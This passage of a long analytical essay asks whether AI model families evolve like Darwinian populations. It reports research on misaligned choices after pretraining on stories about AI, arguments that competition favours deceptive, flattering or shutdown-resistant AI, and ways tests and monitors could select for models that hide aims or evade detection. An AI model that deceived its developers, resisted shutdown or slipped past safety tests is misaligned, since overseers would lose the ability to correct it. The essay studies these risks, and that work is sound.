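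Real networks are less regular, but Wei and colleagues find the same tendency in their general model and in experiments with artificial data and small images. They also show that a model's stability depends on other models in the network. An error can pass from one model to another and back, and their guarantee that errors fade holds only if no such loop amplifies errors on average.

Training on a shared web can make model families more alike without causing any of them to collapse. This is partly a disadvantage for a family with distinctive strengths, because its published text can help competitors' models learn what its developer taught it with private data.

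### What models learn about AI from the web

AI-generated text can also affect how a model describes itself. When a chatbot introduces itself as another company's model, a likely cause is that its training data included that model's conversations. Whether the developer copied those conversations on purpose or a crawler happened to collect them can't be determined from the mistake alone.

Descriptions of AI might shape models' behavior more generally. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave more. They pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary data, and another received the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and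 stories, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, the model chose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the scenarios.

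| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The small effect of the bad examples didn't extend to those situations. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, so extra stories about bad AI don't necessarily make a finished model worse. This may be because post-training can correct a behavior more easily if the model has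 already learned to recognize it.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind from scratch because of the cost. The differences are still large enough to show that text about AI can influence a later model's choices. Other AI models wrote the synthetic documents, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, so the experiment also tested how models' writing affects other models. However, the researchers chose what the documents depicted, and ordinary AI text on the web may have a much weaker effect.

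### Changed data and changed selection

AI text on the web clearly passes the first test for niche construction. By one estimate, it affects around a quarter of pages, so models, or people using them, have significantly modified the environment from which later models learn. The change also lasts, because retiring a Claude model doesn't remove the pages it helped write, and archives such as Common Crawl keep copies even if the original sites close.

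The test of changed selection is much harder to pass. None of the experiments shows that AI text on the web has changed which kinds of model people keep, copy or build on. Collapse, growing similarity and the effects of stories about AI are changes in what a model learns, so they belong to development, though a developmental systems theorist could count the altered web as part of what later models inherit.

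*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) describes an experiment in which the training data determined what each model learned, while a separate test determined which training recipes spread. Small language models learned from computer code that relies heavily on brackets, and each recipe set how much of that code kept its brackets. The test measured how well a model distinguished valid code from code with rearranged brackets. Models that had never seen brackets scored about zero, while those trained with all the brackets in place scored 0.78. Dalla Riva then let recipes whose models scored well leave more copies. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89%.

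Dalla Riva calls the entry of model text into later training data "a niche-construction problem" but does not build the feedback into the theory. To count as niche construction in the strict sense, the feedback would have to affect how later models are selected. This could happen with software. If Claude writes much of a company's code in a style that Claude models handle especially well, later models will have to work with that code. The company then has a reason to choose another Claude model, and Anthropic has a reason to keep whatever produces the style. The code would affect selection even if no developer ever trained a model on it.

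Researchers could test whether AI text on the web changes selection by training models with several recipes on a recent crawl, and training others with the same recipes on a copy in which comparable human pages replace the AI ones. If every recipe did worse by the same amount on the original crawl, AI text would have changed only how the models developed. It would have changed selection too if it altered which recipes did best and developers copied the winners.

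### Whose niche is it?

The detectors in the three web surveys estimate whether AI helped write a page, but they don't identify the model. Even if they did, each family's text would still enter a web that the developers of competing families also crawl. Suppose that AI text makes every family 10% less successful. In the replicator dynamics, *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> both fall by 10%, the change cancels out, and each family's share is the same as it would have been without the AI text. A shared change alters selection only if it affects some families more than others.

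AI text on the web probably affects some model families more than others. A company with a large store of human text depends less on new web pages. AI text is about twice as common on pages only in English as on pages with no English, so companies that train mainly on other languages may encounter less of it. Subliminal learning might also carry hidden traits in Claude's published text to new Claude models more easily than to Qwen models, if the Claude models share a pretrained base.

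An unequal effect is not necessarily an adaptation. AI text would be an adaptation of the Claude family only if Claude models that put a certain kind of text on the web left more successors because of it. Most of this text is better described as a by-product of people using Claude for their own purposes. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* notes that niche construction in the broad sense need not be adaptive and can affect other species, so a by-product can still count as niche construction.

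The standard for an extended phenotype is higher. A habit of recommending Claude in published answers could qualify if it came from differences in the weights and led people to make more models from those weights. The company's Claude-style code could qualify in the same way. But if Anthropic trained each new model from scratch, the old weights would not benefit from the family's success. Only something that does get copied, such as the training recipe, could benefit.

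### Filtering as a counterforce

Developers can filter AI text out of web data before training on it. Suppose that 24% of pages contain AI text, and that a filter removes 90% of these and mistakenly removes 1% of the others. About 3% of the remaining pages would then contain AI text. Developers can also use web crawls from before ChatGPT, although these contain nothing about later events.

Filters remove less AI text where detectors are weak. Binoculars, one of the detectors Visokay and colleagues evaluated, caught only 15% of AI text in a test on languages other than English. They estimate that 17% of pages with no English contain AI text. If a filter caught 15% of those pages and removed no human-written ones, about 15% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. Knowing the share of AI text may also not be enough. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that studies of collapse describe how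 it happens but give developers no procedure for judging an unlabeled collection of text.

Removing all AI text would also discard useful text. The good examples that worked so well in Tice and colleagues' experiment were written by AI. A developer might therefore want to remove careless AI text and add carefully chosen AI text of its own.

Filtering weakens the link between the web and what models learn, much as a burrow protects an animal from a changing climate. But AI text could still change selection by making filters more valuable. In 2019, a strict filter would mostly have removed good human pages from web data, so a training recipe without one might have produced the better model. On today's web, the recipe with the filter might produce the better model. If developers tried both and kept the better one, selection would have favored filtering because of what earlier models wrote, and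 the case would meet even the test for evolution by niche construction. If engineers instead foresaw the problem and added a filter to every recipe, the data would be just as clean, but selection would have had no competing variants to act on.

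## Market selection, breeding and directed design

Engineers who foresee a problem and fix it in every training recipe improve their models without any selection. Selection occurs when companies try out several models and build on the best, and when customers and outside developers choose among models. The differences between one release and the next therefore usually come from both engineering and selection. Separating their effects requires a measure of each model's fitness, and there are several possible measures.

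### What counts as success for a model

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) defines the fitness of an AI system as its "degree of propagation", which is broader than its number of offspring and covers copying, imitation and becoming more common. One of the paper's examples is the web browser Chrome, which propagates when people download it. Microsoft's Edge uses the same underlying technology, so a person who switches from Chrome to Edge reduces Chrome's user count but not the spread of that technology.

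The possible measures for models can differ in similar ways. Users and revenue affect what a company builds next, because a product that sells well gives the company money and a reason to improve it. But that money may not benefit the descendants of the model that earned it. If Anthropic used revenue from Fable 5 to train a new model from random weights, Fable 5's weights would leave no offspring.

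Downloads count copies of an open model, but most of those copies may never be used to make another model. Quantized models, for example, are rarely used this way, so one could be on a million laptops and have no descendants. The number of derivatives is closer to the offspring that biologists count. But a model with three derivatives that other people build on may eventually have more descendants than one with fifty that nobody develops further. The weights of a closed model such as Claude pass to a new model only when the developer chooses them as the base for a successor.

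Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners because of its hacking ability. It did badly on most of these measures because the public never had the chance to accept or reject it. It may still be an ancestor of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Direct users | Public downloads | Outside derivatives | Base for a later release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A few partners | None | None | Undisclosed |
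| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | None | None | Undisclosed |
| A quantized Qwen model | Possibly many | Possibly many | Almost always none | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Probably few | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Qwen3-1.7B |

Different measures of fitness can make selection appear to act in opposite directions. Mythos Preview lost nearly all its potential users because of its skill at hacking, but the abilities behind that skill could make it an attractive base for a successor. Selection would then appear to act against those abilities if fitness were measured by users, but in their favor if it were measured by successors. Successors and derivatives are the better measure of evolutionary fitness because only they carry a model's traits forward. Users and revenue are among the causes of that fitness.

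### Separating selection from engineering

The Price equation can separate selection from engineering. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let *z* again be a parent's trait and *w* its relative fitness. If its offspring differ from it by Δ*z* on average, the mean of the whole next generation is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the parents' mean, E(*z*), gives

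Δ*z̄* = E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The second step works because relative fitness always averages 1. Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a test and have 0, 1 and 2 successors, respectively. Their developers engineer each successor to score 15 points higher than its parent.

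| | Score, *z* | Successors, *w* | Successors' scores | *wz* | *w*Δ*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Second model | 60 | 1 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Third model | 70 | 2 | 85, 85 | 140 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 1 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 15 |

The average score rises by 21.7 points, from 60 to 81.7. Selection contributes 6.7 points and engineering contributes the other 15. If the developers had only copied their models, the next generation would have averaged 66.7. If every model had left one improved successor, the average would have been 75.

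Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example, ten extra points bring one extra successor, so the slope is 0.1. The variance is 66.7, so the product is again 6.7.

The selection term changes if fitness is measured in users instead of successors. Suppose the first model gets one million users, the second gets two million, and the third gets none because its developer withholds it from the public. Then *w* is 1, 2 and 0, and the selection term is −3.3.

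The division is also less clear-cut when engineers improve some models more than others. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* writes the equation as Cov(*w*, *z*′) + E(*z*′ − *z*), where *z*′ is the average trait of a parent's offspring. Both versions give 6.7 and 15 in the original example. But if engineers added nothing to the first model, 10 points to the second and 20 to the third, the average would rise by 23.3 points. Gardner's version attributes 6.7 of those points to selection, while the other attributes 13.3. The versions differ because the models that engineers improved most also left the most successors, and each version counts that overlap in a different term. Companies that assign their best engineers to their best model would create this overlap.

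Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and doesn't predict anything. It also doesn't show what caused a difference in fitness. The 6.7 points would be the same whether customers had abandoned the weakest model, a manager had canceled it, or its developer had gone bankrupt for unrelated reasons. Researchers can reduce the role of luck by using a model's expected number of successors instead of the actual number, but they would need many more than three models to estimate the expected number.

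The dispute over AI evolution is partly about the relative size of the two terms. If selection is large and favors traits that nobody wants, those traits can spread despite developers' intentions. If engineering is much larger, developers can usually correct them. The dispute is also about who or what causes the selection, which the equation does not specify.

### Hendrycks: competition as natural selection

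Hendrycks argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection requires only Lewontin's three conditions.
2. AI development meets these conditions. Different users want different systems, developers copy and adapt earlier systems, and the more useful ones spread.
3. Competition limits what developers can choose. A company or an army that rejects a more effective system loses ground to rivals that accept it.
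4. Selfish traits often help a system propagate.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

The second step depends on a loose standard of heredity. Hendrycks doesn't require reproduction, and counts a model trained from scratch as inheriting traits if its developer reuses an effective architecture, data set or training environment. This resemblance is real, but fitness is harder to assign when a new model has no particular parent among the old ones. The successes that count toward fitness may then be those of a training recipe or a company rather than a model.

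To support the third step, Hendrycks describes how AI has become harder to inspect as it has become more capable. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities their makers had not expected. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that AI becomes selfish, since AlphaZero did not spread by making itself hard to turn off.

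For the fourth step, Hendrycks compares an AI agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes get better results. A system that is part of a company's daily operations is also harder to shut down, and a system can win users by telling them what they want to hear.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps a system's information propagate at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes the fourth step easy to accept but weakens the conclusion, because a program that replaces clerks would not necessarily resist being switched off.

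People choose which AI systems to copy, but Hendrycks argues that competition restricts these choices so heavily that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful. A manager who must adopt the most profitable system to keep a company in business has little choice, so "nearly all industrial AI development" would count as natural selection. bturtel similarly describes natural selection as a force that shapes AI regardless of what people intend.

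### Boudry and Friederich: AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Its first two steps need only the minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets. Its expectation that AIs will be selfish is based on wild organisms, whose reproduction nobody plans.

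Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) cites an experiment that produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Competition to reproduce can therefore favor the opposite of selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich give three reasons for regarding AI as domesticated. The first is foresight, since engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Engineers also judge the results, which Boudry and Friederich think matters more, because a breeder can produce a tame animal even from random variation by choosing which animals reproduce.

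They also point out that wild populations mostly evolve by small steps, whereas a developer can replace a whole design at once. Such a redesign would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation.

Their third reason is control of reproduction, the usual test of domestication in biology. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. People at OpenAI decided to develop and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Anthropic had even tighter control over Mythos Preview, since it decided both who could use the model and whether to build on it.

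Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits of domesticated systems depend on what their breeders want, so there is no general reason to expect selfishness. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Competition between breeders could still produce results that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, and both industries have become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and accidents are costly. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

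They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft do, and that its makers understand it less well. But people bred useful plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes, although they occasionally produced a poisonous variety of potato.

The comparison with aviation is weakest for the traits that worry Hendrycks, because customers have less reason to select against them. A plane crash is visible and kills the airline's own customers. A model that flatters people may please the users who decide whether to keep it, and a model that is good at hacking mainly harms people who never chose it.

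The Price equation can make this disagreement more precise by separating the effect of selection from the effect of developers' changes to each successor. Suppose that three models mislead their users in 10%, 20% and 30% of answers. Users like the misleading answers, so the models leave 0, 1 and 2 successors, respectively. Selection alone would raise the average rate of misleading answers from 20% to 26.7%. If developers train each successor to mislead 10 percentage points less often than its parent, the average instead falls to 16.7%. If they notice only some of the misleading answers and reduce each successor's rate by only 4 points, the average rises to 22.7%. Neither Hendrycks nor Boudry and Friederich estimate these two effects for a real trait, so we can't tell from their arguments alone which is larger.

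*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) warns that when companies and campaigns optimize language models to win sales, votes or attention, the models may gain approval at the expense of truthfulness. Developers change a model directly when they train it, so this effect belongs in the transmission term. Market pressure can therefore make models less honest even if every model leaves the same number of successors. This supports Hendrycks's worry about competition but not the claim that natural selection is the cause.

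An intelligent model might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a model would already have to be selfish, so the scenario doesn't explain how selfishness evolves. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich are right that hidden aims are not evidence of evolution, but training might accidentally produce a slight selfish tendency, which selection could then strengthen if developers' tests missed it.

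Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that the result could be very dangerous if AI systems reproduced and competed for many generations without human supervision, as feral animals do.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS. According to its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They think current technology is moving toward the more dangerous ecosystem scenarios. Their distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI.

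In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses two examples. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets a goal for the programs, and parasites evolve among them, followed by parasites of those parasites, all safely contained in the simulation. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a newer system that selects a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result.

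Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry regards it as breeding, because people chose the two sets of programming problems that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry is right that people set the criterion, but the criterion doesn't determine every trait that spreads, because any habit that tends to accompany high scores will spread too.

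Müller and colleagues object to comparing AI development with domestication partly because people select for different traits in each. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect human control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which could make a system better at deceiving people and escaping control.

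Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one field does not produce a desire to escape. The example is weaker evidence about agents that write code and operate computers, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control favors whatever evades it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose that 100 models have a dangerous trait that a test can usually detect, and five others have a form of it that the test always misses. If developers use the test to remove 90 of the 100, the undetectable form rises from about 5% of the dangerous models to a third. This would be evolution rather than culling only if people then built new models from the survivors.

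Their objection about open models applies most directly to Qwen. When weights are public, models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which ones spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docile models, but a social media platform may then favor derivatives that hold people's attention, and criminals may favor ones that are good at attacking computers. Later rounds of selection can restore traits that the original developer removed.

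Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from thousands of people making separate choices, often without thinking about the long-term result. Because their aims differed, they produced many kinds of dog, so having many selectors may make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish. A criminal who selects a model for hacking is also a breeder, but with bad aims. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from people's pursuit of profit.

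### The exchange of July 2026

A shorter version of Boudry's reply appeared in PNAS as a commentary, together with a response. The commentary accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called Müller and colleagues' view of how close it is "overstated". Boudry had already argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, that the outcome of AI evolution hinges on what kind of selection AI systems face and who decides which of them reproduce.

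Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this ignores the harm of doing without a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, and settling it would not show whether AI development is breeding or ecology.

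Their second argument is that even a careful breeder can fail. People will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. Over a million tasks, it would fail about 100 times. Boudry replies that breeders have always selected animals by their visible traits. That is true, but a breeder's rare mistake is usually one bad animal, whereas every copy of a faulty model has the same fault.

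The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry holds that language models only appear to deceive, because their spread does not depend on whether they fool anyone. A moth's misleading wing pattern, by contrast, spreads because it fools predators.

This is mostly right for a running copy of Claude, which leaves no descendants no matter what it tells a customer. It is less convincing for an open model. If a Qwen derivative attracted more users by exaggerating its reliability, and some of those users built further models from it, its success at misleading people would affect how many descendants it had. This would be the same feedback that Boudry finds in moths, even if the model had no desires.

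Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without human direction in experiments. They think this makes an ecosystem scenario possible, but they don't regard the copying as a result of evolution.

### Are many selectors a breeder?

People still decide whether to copy most open models, so the main question is whether many separate human decisions amount to breeding or to ecology. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a particular result in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals or plants they like best and change the breed without planning to. Boudry and Friederich mention this distinction. Unconscious selection is an intermediate case, and it seems to fit open models better than either side's preferred comparison.

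Unconscious selection involves human choices but need not lead to anything people want. Suppose some users of Qwen derivatives prefer formal answers and others prefer casual ones. Their choices will partly cancel out, as Boudry's argument about diversity suggests. But nearly all of them may dislike refusals. If derivatives that rarely refuse get 20% more copies per round than the others, their share will rise from 10% to about 41% in ten rounds. More of the models in circulation would then help criminals, even if no user wanted that.

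Having diverse selectors therefore protects against a trait only if they disagree about that trait or about something correlated with it. It also matters whether anyone can reverse the trend. Anthropic can stop offering a Claude model, and outsiders have no copies to breed from, whereas Alibaba cannot recall the Qwen weights it has published. Gemma's license is frequently replaced with looser ones, often in violation of the original terms, which suggests that a developer's rules do not reliably control what happens to open models either. In this respect, Claude is much closer to a domesticated species than Qwen's derivatives are.

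Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for telling breeder and ecosystem settings apart. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether changes to things such as its memory, tools or weights persist
- how new variants arise
- what rewards or market pressures select among them
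- what access it has to the outside world

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent that cover prompts, memory and tools as well as weights.

Such records would be very useful, but a high score on these properties would not settle whether people are breeding the systems. Qwen's derivatives already vary, keep their changes and face selection, which is all compatible with Boudry's picture of many breeders. Most of Rana and Singh's thresholds are prohibitions, such as a ban on agents that acquire computing resources by themselves, rather than measured levels at which breeding becomes ecology.

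Researchers could test more directly for selection that nobody intended. They could measure a trait that model-makers rarely check, such as how often a model misleads its users, in several hundred open models soon after release, then count each model's derivatives a year later. They would also need to ask the makers of those derivatives why they chose their base models, and compare models that were similar in size, license, test scores and whatever else the makers mentioned. If models that misled users more often still had more derivatives, selection would be favoring a trait that the makers had not chosen.

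The researchers would then have to measure the same trait in the derivatives. If fine-tuning reliably removed it, the transmission term would cancel the selection, and Boudry's confidence in domestication would be justified for that trait. If the derivatives kept the trait and left more derivatives of their own, the ecological description would fit better, even though a person had approved every copy.

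A trend toward safer models would not settle the matter. Boudry cites the argument that competition has pushed companies toward better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. But those scores could rise because companies abandoned their worse models or because they retrained every model, and only the first is selection. The scores also come mainly from official releases, which companies control most tightly, so they are weak evidence about derivatives that other people make.

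Attempts to remove a harmful open model would also test how much control people still have over its reproduction. If Hugging Face deleted the model and it disappeared from use, people would still have some control. If altered copies kept returning under new names, and the ones that lasted were those that moderators found hardest to recognize, the removals would be selecting for evasion.

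## How far a model family is a Darwinian population

The dispute over AI's domestication assumes that models form populations that can evolve, since breeding and ecology are both ways of changing a population. Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population as "a collection of particular things" that can evolve by natural selection, and a Darwinian individual as any member of one. Whether Fable 5.2 is a Darwinian individual therefore depends on whether it belongs to such a population, and has little to do with how complex or lifelike it is.

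Some populations are better examples than others. In a paradigm case, selection can build up complex adaptations over many generations. In a marginal case, it can change the population only weakly or in some respects. Godfrey-Smith places populations between these extremes with a set of measures. Some of these, such as bottleneck and integration, describe how the members reproduce. Five others describe the population itself:

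- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation (V) is how much the members differ.
- Continuity (C) is how far similar members have similar fitness.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is how far differences in reproductive success come from the members' own traits, rather than from their circumstances.
- Reproductive competition (α) is how far one member's reproductive success comes at the expense of another's.

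Low H limits how much adaptation can accumulate, and with no V there is nothing to select. The other three need more explanation.

Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighboring points are similar organisms. If C is high, the landscape has smooth hills that a population can climb by small improvements. A landscape with low C consists of isolated spikes, where almost any change to an organism makes it much less fit, so the population stays on its spike even if there is a higher one nearby.

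Godfrey-Smith explains S with the example of twins whose traits do not explain their difference in success: one is killed by lightning before reproducing, and the other has many offspring. If most differences in success are of this kind, S is low and the population changes mainly by drift. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats the contrast between drift and selection as a matter of degree, measured by S and C, and not as a contrast between opposing forces.

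The single-celled organisms used earlier to illustrate Lewontin's conditions show what α adds. There were 50 As with three offspring each and 50 Bs with one each, and after three generations the Bs' share had fallen to about 4%. If nothing limits growth, there are still 50 Bs, alongside 1,350 As. If there is room for only 100 organisms, about four Bs remain, and they will soon be gone. The Bs' share is the same in both cases, but they die out only when they have to compete with the As for room.

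### Who belongs to the population

Competition also helps determine where one population ends and another begins. In the 2011 exchange with Godfrey-Smith, the biologist David Queller argues that when a gene copies itself to a new place in the genome, the copy no longer competes with the alternatives at its old site, so it has entered a different population. Something similar happens when a hospital fine-tunes a Qwen chat model to sort medical records. The new model still descends from Qwen, but nobody looking for a chat model would consider it.

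In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, the philosopher John Matthewson (2015) agrees that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations that undergo paradigm natural selection, but argues that exchangeability must also unite their members. The biologist Alan Templeton used this concept to define species. Roughly, two organisms are exchangeable if the descendants of either could take the other's place. An oak and the grass beneath it compete for water, but they aren't exchangeable because the grass's descendants could never take the oak's place.

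Models can also compete without being exchangeable. A small Qwen model and a very large one compete for the attention of people who build derivatives, but the large one will not run on a phone. Someone who needs a small base model is more likely to compare the small Qwen model with a Gemma or Llama model of the same size. Those three small models are better candidates for a single population than three Qwen models of different sizes and purposes.

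A model family therefore differs from a Darwinian population in one respect, because its members are grouped by a shared name or ancestor rather than by competition with one another. Qwen's derivatives probably belong to several Darwinian populations, each of which also contains models from other families. The scores for Qwen below describe how its derivatives fare in those populations.

Populations can also become less Darwinian over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled ancestors that competed with one another. Body cells still divide and mutate, but they compete much less, except in cancer. A cell contributes to the next generation of animals only if it is in the germ line, which depends on its location rather than its quality. Both α and S are therefore low. Anthropic de-Darwinizes the running copies of Claude in a similar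 way by keeping the weights private, because no copy can then found a new line of models, however well it performs. If someone stole the weights and published them, any copy could found a new line.

### Scoring Claude and Qwen against bacteria

Bacteria growing in a flask make a good standard, because they evolve quickly and biologists understand why.

| Measure | Bacteria in a flask | Open Qwen derivatives | Closed Claude succession |
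|---|---|---|---|
| H | High: each daughter cell gets an almost exact copy of the genome | High for light fine-tunes, which stay close to their parents in weights and behavior | Unknown: Anthropic doesn't disclose starting weights, and shared data or staff could also make releases alike |
| V | High: a huge number of cells keeps producing mutants | High: people train models for many purposes, although quantized copies differ little from the original | Low: only a handful of distinct models are in use at once |
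| C | Fairly high: many mutations change growth only slightly | Medium: a small change in weights usually changes answers slightly, but a narrow lead on a test may attract many more developers | Unknown: Anthropic changes many things between releases, so there are no small steps to compare |
| S | High: cells share the same conditions, so faster growth usually decides | Medium: quality matters, but so do the uploader's reputation and the timing | Medium: test results influence what Anthropic builds on, but so do budgets and schedules |
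| α | High: all the cells draw on the same limited food | Medium: most developers choose one base from several, but they can use more, and old models remain available | Medium: few models can become the base for a successor, but many releases are never rivals for that role |

These scores are rough judgments, and Claude's also depend on which models count as members. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training, and it may abandon some candidates that the public never learns about. If it regularly chose among many candidates and trained the next model from the winner, V and α would be higher than in the table.

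If we count only released models, the succession has so few members that luck can easily outweigh selection. Suppose that each generation is a random draw from the one before, as in the Wright-Fisher model, and that one member has a trait that makes it 10% more likely to be drawn as a parent. In a population of 1,000, the trait raises the chance that that member's descendants eventually replace all the others from 0.1% to about 18%, roughly a 180-fold increase. In a population of four, it raises the chance from 25% to about 33%, an increase of only about a third.

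The medium score for S does not exclude Qwen's derivatives from being a Darwinian population. Queller considers a similar problem with genes, where a useful variant can disappear because it sits close to a harmful one on the same chromosome and the two are inherited together. Queller prefers to say that the useful variant is still subject to selection but is in an unfortunate environment. A good derivative that nobody notices because its uploader is unknown is in the same position. Selection on quality still occurs, but it is slower and less reliable than in a flask.

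On these scores, the Qwen derivatives are much closer to the bacteria than the Claude releases are. This is mainly because there are more Qwen derivatives and their parentage is known, both of which result from publishing the weights.

### When model lineages would evolve

Dalla Riva states the conditions for Darwinian evolution among models more formally. The organisms in this account are whole trained models with fixed weights. Training is their development, and they reproduce when someone fine-tunes them, distills them or uses them to make the next release. Model lineages form a Darwinian population over some period if they meet four conditions:

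1. Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, tokenizer, training recipe or data.
2. Changes to this inherited structure make lineages differ in which states of the world their models can tell apart.
3. The better a lineage is expected to do in deployment, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
4. Success in deployment depends on the performance of the whole model.

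Heredity, variation and differences in reproduction follow almost immediately from these conditions, so the main task is to check whether they hold. Qwen's derivatives easily meet the first condition and probably meet the second. Claude models also meet the first, but possibly only because Dalla Riva accepts a recipe or a data set as inherited structure. The third is doubtful for both families. People may choose a Qwen model because it fits on their computer, and Anthropic may have built on Mythos Preview even though it never released that model to the public.

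Predicting how such a population will evolve takes stronger assumptions. Fitness must depend only on how well a model performs, not on how common it is. Parents must leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, and the population's next state must depend only on its present state. Under these assumptions, selection pushes lineages toward models that preserve the distinctions their tasks require.

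The assumption that a model's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is seems especially unrealistic for open models. People write guides, software and adapters for popular base models, which makes those models more attractive. Suppose that two base models are equally good, that A has 60% of the derivatives and B has 40%, and that each one's fitness is proportional to its share. Under the replicator dynamics, A's share rises to 69% after one round. If B is 20% better, A's share still rises to 65%, and A eventually takes over because it started with more derivatives.

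Dalla Riva tested the theory on a population of very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. In each generation, selection changed the population's average error by some amount, Δ. Dalla Riva compared this with the change expected from the models' fitness and divided the difference by the standard deviation that random sampling should produce:

*z* = (Δ − E[Δ]) / *σ*.

If the theory describes the process correctly, *z* should have a root mean square of about 1 and fall within the theory's 95% band about 95% of the time. The results were 1.05 and 96%. Selection toward lower error was weak but persistent. The close fit supports the mathematics but is not evidence about real markets, because the experiment imposed the sampling rule that the theory assumes.

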